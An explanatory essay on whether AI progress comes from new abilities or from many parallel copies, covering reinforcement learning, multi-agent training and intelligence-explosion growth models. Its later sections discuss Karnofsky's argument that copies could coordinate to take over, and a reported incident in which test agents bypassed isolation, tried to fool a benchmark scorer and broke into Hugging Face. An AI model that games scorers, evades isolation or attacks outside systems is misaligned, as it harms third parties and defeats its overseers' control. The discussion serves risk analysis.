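The main evidence that reinforcement learning can create new skills is that it can teach models to combine familiar ones. In *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a language model to apply artificial rules to strings of letters. For example, if g doubles each letter and f reverses the string, applying g and then f turns "abc" into "aabbcc" and then "ccbbaa". The model first learned the separate rules, then received rewards for applying two in sequence. It learned to combine pairs of rules it had not seen together,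 and to combine more than two.

The skill carried over to a different task. The model had learned that task's basic operations, but reinforcement learning had never trained it to combine them. When Yuan and colleagues instead trained the model to predict the next token on the same data, it acquired neither ability. This suggests that reinforcement learning taught the model a general way of combining steps rather than a list of answers.

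However, many copies could also have combined the rules if an operator had told one copy to apply g and another to apply f to the result. Training therefore gave a single instance an ability that the copies could already have had together if the task had been divided this way.

The conditions for learning to combine skills are still unclear. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested a model on chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to chains of three to five parts if it had already learned from worked examples of two-part chains, but training on the same long chains brought no improvement if it had practised only the separate parts. This may be because a model that almost never completes a chain has almost no successful attempts to learn from, but the experiment does not establish this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language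 Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practising separate skills may not be enough. In that study, practising combined tasks improved the separate skills too.

How new a combination is also matters. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built problems to distinguish three kinds of generalisation:

- **Exploratory:** using the same method on a harder case. A model might practise counting rectangles inside an octagon, then have to count them inside a dodecagon.
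- **Compositional:** using two methods together. A model that has learned to find common factors of whole numbers and to factorise polynomials might have to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1.
- **Transformative:** replacing a familiar method with a different one. A model might practise counting possible words by listing cases, then have to count words of length n made from three letters, each of which can appear at most n − 1 times. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat one letter throughout, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

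Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on such problems and found clear gains in exploratory generalisation, limited gains in compositional generalisation and little or none in transformative generalisation. Transformative generalisation is the closest of the three to what Galois did with the fifth-degree equation. But the better method in the transformative problems was a standard one that the models had probably seen in earlier training, so the test measured whether they would use it rather than whether they could invent it.

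Others think the training was too short. ProRL, a 2025 project by Nvidia researchers, reported that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if it continues long enough. Yang tested ProRL v2, a version trained for 3,000 steps, and found only three problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts and ProRL v2 solved in at least half of its own. But ProRL v2 accounted for two of the five real gains in physics, and its reach would have risen to 6.7 percentage points if Yang had counted problems on which the base model ran out of tokens as unsolved. Longer training may therefore help, although Yang found almost no relation between the number of training steps and reach across the models.

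*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the result depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. This fits most of the evidence. A model that sometimes succeeds becomes more reliable, one that can do the parts may learn to combine them, and one that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. This explanation does not cover how far a model could get through many rounds of training, each of which makes slightly harder problems possible.

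### Turning many attempts into one better model

Training can also teach a single copy to do what previously took many copies. In expert iteration, a system makes many attempts at a problem or searches through many possible solutions, and keeps the best result. The developer then trains the model to produce such results directly, and uses the improved model in the next round.

Suppose a developer can run only 1,000 attempts at each problem. The model solves easy problems 1% of the time and hard ones once in 100 million attempts. A thousand attempts will solve nearly every easy problem, but have only about a one in 100,000 chance of solving a particular hard one. The developer then trains the model on the successful solutions. If this raises its success rate on the hard problems to 1%, the next thousand attempts at each will solve nearly all of those too. Without training, the developer would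 have needed about 69 million attempts for an even chance of solving each hard problem.

This works only if what the model learns from easy problems helps with hard ones, and it may not. When Yang trained a model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%. The model did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test set. This was a small experiment with one model, so larger and more varied training might do better.

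The best-known successes are AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, and its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero started with random play. Before each move, it explored about 1,600 possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected and the winner of the game. The improved network then made later searches more effective. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

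The network also became much stronger at playing without the search. By the end of a longer training run, it could play this way about as well as the complete AlphaGo system that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The network had learned to do by itself part of what had required a long search.

Reinforcement learning on hard problems is limited by a lack of successful attempts. Go avoids this because when two equal copies play each other, one of them wins, so every game includes a success to learn from. The rules also determine the winner without error. Yue and colleagues add that there are far more possible texts than possible moves in Go. A language model that stays close to its usual output may never find a new idea, but if it strays far, it will mostly produce nonsense.

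Paul Christiano's plan for training an AI to imitate people who have help from its copies, known as iterated amplification, uses the same cycle without requiring a verifier. If A(M) is the answer that a person gives with help from many copies of model M, each round of training aims at

Mₙ₊₁ ≈ A(Mₙ).

Suppose a model, M₀, imitates a person working alone. M₁ then imitates a person who can consult 100 copies of M₀, and M₂ imitates a person who can consult 100 copies of M₁. If the imitation were perfect, one copy of M₂ would give the answer that 10,101 people could produce together. Each round of training would let a single copy do what had previously taken a person and 100 copies. But this method needs questions that can be divided into parts, and errors in imitation could accumulate from round to round. If the copies share a false belief, training on their combined answers would reinforce it.

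### Teamwork as a trained ability

Training can also make copies better at working together. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown said that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them a shared objective and tools for exchanging messages. Brown said that working together is very difficult to train.

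Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted such a change. Developers at the time often wrote detailed instructions for teams of agents. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, assigned jobs such as checking citations and stated how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected models to learn to make these decisions themselves, because no fixed instructions could suit every task.

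A team of agents is hard to train because its members produce a result together. If eight agents write a program that works, the developer may not know which of them helped. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, avoided part of this problem when it trained Kimi K2.5 for its Agent Swarm feature. It trained only the coordinating agent and left the weights of the other agents unchanged.

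Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained all the members of a team together. An agent called the CEO can hire up to eight others, and all of them share the same weights. They communicate through a message board and can read each other's full records. For most tasks, the researchers ran 16 teams and compared their total rewards. If a team did better than average, training made everything its members had written more likely, even if some of them had contributed nothing. Over many runs, useful behaviour should appear more often in successful teams, so training should reinforce it more.

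Each team also had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Without a limit, a single agent could have earned the same reward by doing the work in sequence, so training would have done less to encourage teamwork. The researchers also penalised teams that hired fewer agents than they were allowed, so team size is not evidence that the agents had learned when more members would help.

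After the training, the researchers tested a team of up to eight hired agents against three alternatives: a single agent, a single agent that had to write as many tokens as the team, and eight independent agents whose results another instance compared.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight independent agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
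| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 56.0% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Typed computer commands (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

The team did far better than one agent on some tasks, but mostly because it wrote more tokens. On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the single agent, a single agent given extra tokens made about four fifths of the same gain. Across 14 benchmarks, the team's average score was less than a point above that of the independent agents. The team's clearest advantage was speed, as it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote as many tokens.

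There is better evidence that teamwork itself was learned. Zarov and colleagues ran Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia had trained from the same base model as Avalon, in the same kind of team. Avalon scored an average of 3.6 points higher in a team than alone, while Nemotron scored 2.7 points lower and a third model, Inkling Small, scored 5.2 points lower. Nemotron and Inkling had not trained in this system and may simply have been unfamiliar with its tools, so the result does not show that they were worse at teamwork in general. A fairer test would use a kind of team that was new to all three models.

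Avalon's agents also organised their work differently as training progressed. At first, every hired agent usually reported to the CEO. Later, the CEO more often hired a lead engineer, who built the main part of the program and whose records the others consulted. In software projects, such leads rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The share of all runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

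## When copies do AI research

Copies of a model could also help to build its successor. Suppose that a developer sets ten thousand copies to look for ways to train a model with less compute. Each copy thinks of a change to the training method and tests it by training a small model. Most of the changes are useless, but twenty each cut the compute needed by 10%. If the savings multiply, the same training now takes 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the compute, so the developer's chips can do the work of about eight times as many. A model trained this way may have abilities that none of the copies has, even though the copies have not improved.

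In Bostrom's terms, the new abilities were within the copies' indirect reach. One copy could have tested all the changes itself, but it would have taken far longer. The gain in AI capabilities from running more copies in a given year therefore depends on how much adding researchers speeds up research.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to describe this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of A is

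(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones.

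With A held fixed, multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the pace by N^λ:

| λ | Pace with 10 times as many researchers | Pace with 100 times as many | Increase in researchers needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 25 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 2 times |
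| 1.4 | 25 times | 631 times | 1.6 times |

Multiplying the number of researchers by 100 therefore speeds up progress tenfold at λ = 0.5 and 25-fold at λ = 0.7. At λ = 0.5, each advance also takes ten times as many researcher-hours, but the faster progress may be worth the extra hours when the researchers are copies.

The number of copies can also grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the hardware available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together these would allow 25 times as many copies each year, whereas total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. At λ = 0.5, 25 times as many researchers would make progress five times as fast, if new ideas did not become harder to find.

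### When progress feeds on itself

Once AI systems do all the research, better software creates more researchers, which it doesn't do in ordinary research. If a model takes half as much compute to run, twice as many copies can run on the same chips, so each doubling of A doubles E. Progress speeds up if the increase in E more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which happens when λ is greater than β.

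In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that the condition probably holds. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In their model, the first AI systems able to do all of AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without additional computing power. Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that this will happen soon, notes that in their illustrative model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, so λ is 1.

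Chan and colleagues use the same equation with higher values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. With these values, each time software quality doubles, keeping up the pace of progress requires about 1.6 times as many researchers. Under full automation, the doubling would supply twice as many researchers, so the growth rate would rise by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling would take 76% as long. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

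Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when it is above 1. The central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are very uncertain. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38.

### What counts as research labour

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research labour multiplies the pace by 2.6. This is odd, because λ is supposed to reflect duplicated work. In Ord's version of the model, λ can't exceed 1. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplication and the difficulty of dividing research among the reasons to expect diminishing returns.

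The explanation may be that Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Compute also grew rapidly over the same period, and some improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains when a developer has a great deal of compute for training and much smaller gains otherwise. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from having more chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the returns look too high for a future in which research labour grows but compute does not. The figure of 1.40 therefore does not measure what happens when an operator starts more copies on the same hardware.

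"Effective labour" in their model also depends on both the number of copies and their capability. In one case they consider, all progress reduces the compute needed to run a model, so E is proportional to the number of copies the chips can support. In another, all progress makes models more capable, and they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The equation is the same in both cases, and one researcher who is twice as productive counts as two ordinary ones.

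If λ is below 1 because researchers get in each other's way, one researcher who works twice as fast gets more done than two ordinary ones, who might duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a given number of smarter AIs will often achieve far more than twice as many of the old kind, and notes that in some fields exceptional people are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. A developer would therefore often do better to use an advance to improve its AI researchers than to run more of them.

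Ord goes further and argues that models of this sort do not describe an intelligence explosion. If A measures efficiency, they describe growth in the quantity of labour, so he calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would if that were faster. But nobody has yet properly modelled the growth of intelligence itself, which is much harder to measure.

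### How much depends on λ

Chan and colleagues' forecast changes a great deal if λ is lower, but how it changes depends on β. Historical data constrain the ratio of the two exponents better than they constrain either one. If research labour and software quality have both grown at steady rates, the equation fits as long as λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of quality, so halving both exponents fits the data equally well. The table compares their values with two alternatives that use λ = 0.6. The second row keeps roughly the same ratio, and the third keeps their β.

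| λ | β | Labour needed to keep up the pace after A doubles | Effect on the growth rate when A doubles | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.6 times | rises 31% | about 1.5 years |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.6 times | rises 12% | about 3 years |
| 0.60 | 1.01 | 3.2 times | falls 25% | never |

The second row is right if human researchers have always got in each other's way this much and copies do so equally. The third is right if human researchers had a λ of 1.40 and copies divide work much less well. So the important comparison is between copies and past human researchers, and a low λ for copies does not by itself rule out an explosion.

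All three rows start from today's pace, so they leave out the jump that would come when automation first adds a huge number of researchers. If the 20 million that Chan and colleagues think one company could run replaced the 10,000 or so people at the leading AI companies, labour would rise 2,000-fold. The formula then gives a pace 45 times as fast at λ = 0.5 and about 200 times as fast at 0.7. These figures stretch the formula far beyond the evidence for it, because nobody has observed anything close to a 2,000-fold increase in researchers on one problem.

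Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't think large teams of agents will speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he didn't rule out threefold, Understanding AI reports. At λ = 0.5, a threefold speed-up needs only nine times as many researchers, so he must expect either a lower λ or some other limit, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

### Estimates from teams of agents

Ord estimates that λ is 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a figure Understanding AI quotes from a recent post. He considers this about the same as economists' estimates for human teams. If he is right about both, the second row of the table is closest to the truth, and progress would accelerate, but more slowly than Chan and colleagues calculate.

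The agents that rebuilt a document converter allow a rough check, because they ran the same model. A team of 128 passed 30% of the hidden tests within half an hour, while a single agent took a little over two hours. The speed-up of about four corresponds to a λ of just under 0.3. This comparison covers only one program and one level of success, and the agents had never trained for a team of that size, so it is weak evidence about λ in general. It does show that λ can differ a great deal between tasks.

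Understanding AI suggests that λ may turn out higher for AI research than for other work. Teams of agents have helped most on long tasks where they can check their progress, and AI research has many such tasks. For example, developers can measure whether a change to a training method lowers the model's error for the same compute. Developers are also getting better at training agents to work together. However, copies share blind spots, and they have no way to notice these in research that lacks a clear measure of progress. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

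### A ceiling on useful researchers

If λ is constant, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many are already at work, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that this cannot be right. He imagines engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. However many join the team, they will not double productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, usually several times over.

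Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelisation technology, meaning whatever allows people or AI systems to divide research, work on the parts simultaneously and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of agents. The amount of useful research labour at any time is the smaller of the labour available and the amount the technology can absorb. If today's tools could keep only 100,000 copies usefully busy, the next 900,000 would add nothing until the tools improved.

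What happens after automation then depends on how fast this ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as research labour. It never matters, and the usual models give the right answer.
2. The ceiling rises more slowly than research labour but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but the pace does not keep increasing.

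Trammell does not claim to know which case applies to AI research. He thinks human researchers have usually been scarce enough that the ceiling seldom mattered, so the historical record contains little evidence about it. This is a serious problem for Eth and Davidson and for Chan and colleagues, whose arguments rely on that record. If he is right, an explosion requires software to have improved faster than the research effort behind it, but that improvement does not guarantee an explosion.

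Copies are easier to coordinate than people, so the limit on how many can work together would probably start much higher for them. Trammell accepts that replacing people with AI could therefore bring a large jump in this limit. But the jump would happen only once, while the number of copies could keep growing. Raising the limit further is itself a research problem, which may also be divisible among only so many researchers.

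He also notes that automation could help in ways other than adding researchers. Each instance may develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and he expects this to happen much faster with AI systems than with people. Developers might also train copies to think differently from one another, so that a team of them became more varied than a human team, though today's copies are much less varied than people. Both changes would require training, and both would improve the copies rather than increase their number.

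### Chips and training runs

Even if good ideas were unlimited, they would still need testing. Forethought names two main obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI takes time to train.

Chan and colleagues find the evidence on the first question mixed. One analysis they cite implies that no such explosion can happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't remove this limit, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. The limit is much looser if small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Researchers already make some predictions this way, but nobody knows how far the method can be extended. A limit on experiments would especially reduce the value of extra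 copies, since a million copies waiting for the same chips would achieve little more than a thousand, though better judgement about which experiments to run would still help.

The second obstacle is an example of serial depth. A copy cannot use the next model's knowledge until somebody has trained that model, and Chan and colleagues say that large training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time, and shows how strongly it affects the growth of improvement. Suppose that every generation takes three months, and that the first improves on its predecessor twofold, the next fourfold, the next eightfold and so on. After two years and eight generations, the total improvement is 2³⁶, or nearly 70 billion, and it remains finite at every later date. If each generation instead took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would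 fit into six months, and the total improvement would grow without limit in that time even if each brought only the same modest gain.

When λ is greater than β, the equation predicts the second kind of growth, in which A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone takes this literally. Some limit must prevent it, and a likely one is a minimum generation time. Running more copies does not shorten a training run, although the copies might find ways to train with less computation or to improve the same model repeatedly after its main training. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.

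### From benchmark scores to research progress

Naam accepts that more agents finish many tasks sooner but argues that they add little to what a system can ultimately solve. In experiments with teams, he says, scores on hard problems have risen roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. Under logarithmic returns, going from ten agents to a hundred adds as many points as going from a hundred to a thousand. He extends the experimental curves to a billion agents and finds gains many orders of magnitude smaller than those the growth models predict.

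If returns to research labour are logarithmic, Naam's conclusion mostly follows. The growth rate then depends on log A / A^β, which must eventually fall if β is above zero, because any positive power of A outgrows log A. Progress would keep speeding up only if ideas never became harder to find. In that case, as Ord shows, A would grow doubly exponentially, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

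The weak step in the argument is the inference from benchmark scores to research. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of tasks, which take one agent 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. The deadline is one hour, and λ is exactly 0.5, so N agents work √N times as fast as one. One agent completes the first group and scores 25%. A hundred agents score 50%, ten thousand score 75%, and a million score 100%. Each hundredfold increase in agents adds 25 points, so the score rises logarithmically until it reaches its maximum at a million agents. But the agents' speed follows a power law throughout, increasing tenfold with every hundredfold increase in their number.

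A logarithmic curve of scores is therefore compatible with Ord's estimate of λ, and the plateau may show only that no benchmark tasks were left to solve. To estimate λ, researchers should compare how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same score. Naam's concession about speed matters here because λ measures speed. The two sets of curves he compares show a score, which has a maximum, and a rate of progress, which has none.

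A narrower version of his argument is still plausible. Some problems may need an idea that no copy would have in any reasonable time, and on those the score curve would flatten because the copies had reached the limit of their ability. Naam thinks AI research needs such conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain itself, and that parallel agents are better suited to searching among known options. The curve can't show which explanation is right. But if a single agent with much more time also fails on the remaining problems, and a better model solves them, then the copies were limited by their ability rather than their number.

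Others think AI research needs fewer breakthroughs than Naam believes. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI systems have suddenly become very good. In both, he says, persistence can turn up many easy discoveries that people have missed. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also expects AI to start automating AI research as it has mathematics, with much faster gains in capability within a year or two. If they are right, most AI research consists of finding small improvements, which many copies can look for at once. But easy discoveries eventually run out, so Patel's argument is a better reason to expect a burst of progress than progress that keeps accelerating.

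The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work the same article summarises, estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, with each step of progress taking more research effort than the last. This finding bears on β, but an explosion is still possible as long as the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the effort each step requires.

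### What the companies measure

The best evidence about λ would come from companies that already use many agents for research. Their published figures describe how much work AI systems do, but mostly don't show how much faster research has become. The companies report these figures themselves, and outsiders can seldom check them.

According to Naam, OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens counted as labour and experiments as progress, the exponent would be log 1.6 / log 124, or about 0.1, and doubling the pace would take about a thousand times as much labour. Both measures are unreliable, because agents use tokens for many things besides planning experiments, the number of experiments depends on the available chips, and one well-chosen experiment can be worth more than ten others. Still, the gap between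 them is good evidence that growth in token use greatly overstates the growth of useful research.

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does. The AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is more informative because research involves much more than code, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the remaining 74% still took people as long as before, and everything had to happen in sequence, then doing the other 26% instantly would make the whole process only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The effect could be larger or smaller if AI mainly did extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

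People also still have to step in. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will succeed. Those successes concern the quality of the work, so a developer who wanted to exploit them would want a good enough model before wanting many copies of it.

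The most direct estimate of AI's effect on the speed of progress comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and studied Anthropic's progress using internal data. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI is responsible for a majority, perhaps about 80%, of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. However, it measured progress with Anthropic's internal index, and outsiders cannot see the data.

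Opinions also differ on how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think the newest systems are probably approaching it.

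None of these measurements separates the number of copies from their quality, because the companies ran more agents and better ones at the same time. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see whether more agents became useful. Repeating the experiment with an older and a newer model, at the same total cost, would also show whether enough copies of the older model can match the newer one, and how many that takes.

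## What the distinction means for catastrophic risk

If enough copies of an older model can match a newer one, some dangers may arise before a better model is built. AI could contribute to a catastrophe by gaining an ability that no present system has, such as designing a weapon that no human expert could design. It could also do so with abilities that present systems already have, if enough copies used them quickly and continuously.

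Computer break-ins show how the number of copies alone could matter. Suppose ten skilled people need a month to break into one well-defended company. Ten thousand AI copies with the same skill could try a thousand companies at once, and each copy could work 168 hours a week instead of 40. No copy would do anything new, but few countries could cope with a thousand such break-ins in the same month.

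New capabilities and parallel copies call for different precautions. A developer can test a new model for a dangerous ability and hold the model back if it finds one. When the danger comes from running many copies, the model may already be on sale, and the risk depends on how many copies somebody can run and what those copies can access.

Running more copies of an AI helps more with some kinds of harm than others. An attempted break-in either works or fails, so an attacker can benefit from thousands of attempts that each have a small chance of success. But somebody with a million designs for a new weapon would still have to build and test them, which is slow. More copies can also lead to new capabilities, because copies that do AI research might produce a model with abilities they lack.

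### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI would not need superhuman intelligence to overpower humanity. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. Using cost estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies would number over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, which might bring their number into the billions.

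This is more than the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues think one company could run, but even 20 million would far outnumber any army. The argument depends more on the copies' skill than on their number. Current systems still fail at many tasks that people do remotely, so Karnofsky's scenario requires a better model than any existing one, though not a superhuman one.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies would coordinate against people, and leaves the reasons to other essays. A critic could accept his numbers and still doubt that millions of copies would settle on one goal and keep to a plan. Copies of one model start with the same tendencies, which should make agreement easier than among strangers. But they also share blind spots, so a bad plan might look good to all of them. Karnofsky also relies on the assumption of coordination when he rejects the idea that spreading AI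 among many companies and governments would create a protective balance of power. He thinks the AI systems could side with each other.

Software also has no body, and people can switch off the computers it runs on. Karnofsky replies that the copies could recruit human allies by persuasion, payment or threats, and could operate robots and military equipment remotely. He expects that a large population of them would find some way to run on computers safe from shutdown. His replies explain more about how a takeover might begin than about how it would succeed. Extra copies cannot always speed up building factories or testing weapons, and any human helper might go to the police. The objection will weaken if people give AI systems control of more machines.

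Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he doubts that people would stop a takeover in time. He compares a takeover to a civil war, in which people start fighting soon after they see a chance to win together. But a large conspiracy is hard to hide. If each of 100 million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plan, about 100 of them would expose it. If the chance were one in a billion, the plan would stay secret about nine times in ten. Real copies would not act independently, so shared caution might keep them all quiet, or thousands might give themselves away at once by making the same mistake.

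### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, which was running the agents, describes this as the first known unauthorised attack by an automated group of agents. OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through a specific flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards.

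METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of what the agents did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

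Many of the test tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

### How the agents worked together

One agent with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task, then sent hundreds of assignments to others. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents passed on parts of their work, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack, other coordinators directed agents into separate "lanes". The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and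 vetoing a plan.

These rules often failed. The main coordinator noted in its reasoning that agents were duplicating too much work, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes a few hours apart. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys.

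The agents' most consequential mistake was one they shared. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Hundreds of agents instead spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist, and the attack grew out of this effort. Near-identical copies that had read the same paper were especially likely to make the same mistake, though a thousand people might have made it too.

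### What came from numbers and what came from skill

A few agents made the discoveries that mattered most. One found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's systems. About eleven hours later, another agent gained much deeper access. With so many agents searching, one was likely to find what most would have missed, and the message board let hundreds of others use each discovery almost at once. A single copy might have found the same things eventually, but probably not within a few days.

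Having many agents also made some experiments possible. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see what the scorer did next. Some agents, often with little of their budget left, agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. These experiments are an exception to the rule that one copy with enough time can do whatever a group can, because each experiment ended the run of the agent that performed it. An operator could get around this by starting a new agent with the old one's notes, but that would also take more than one copy.

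METR did not compare these agents with isolated ones, and it cautions that the difficulty of the milestones is hard to judge. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and their coordination may have both helped and distracted them. METR also had to use AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it warns that these readers may have made the activity look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

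Training clearly mattered too. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In rare cases, agents had also learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and this behavior had been reinforced. The research model made up 95% of the agents involved, which fits this explanation, but that share also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI launched. A thousand copies of a much weaker model might never have found a way in.

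### What the incident means for the objections

The incident weakens the objection that copies could not coordinate. Nobody told these agents to work together, yet more than 50 were using the board within hours of its first message. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and in the cases METR saw, those that considered tampering with their records aimed to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems would ever coordinate to seize power.

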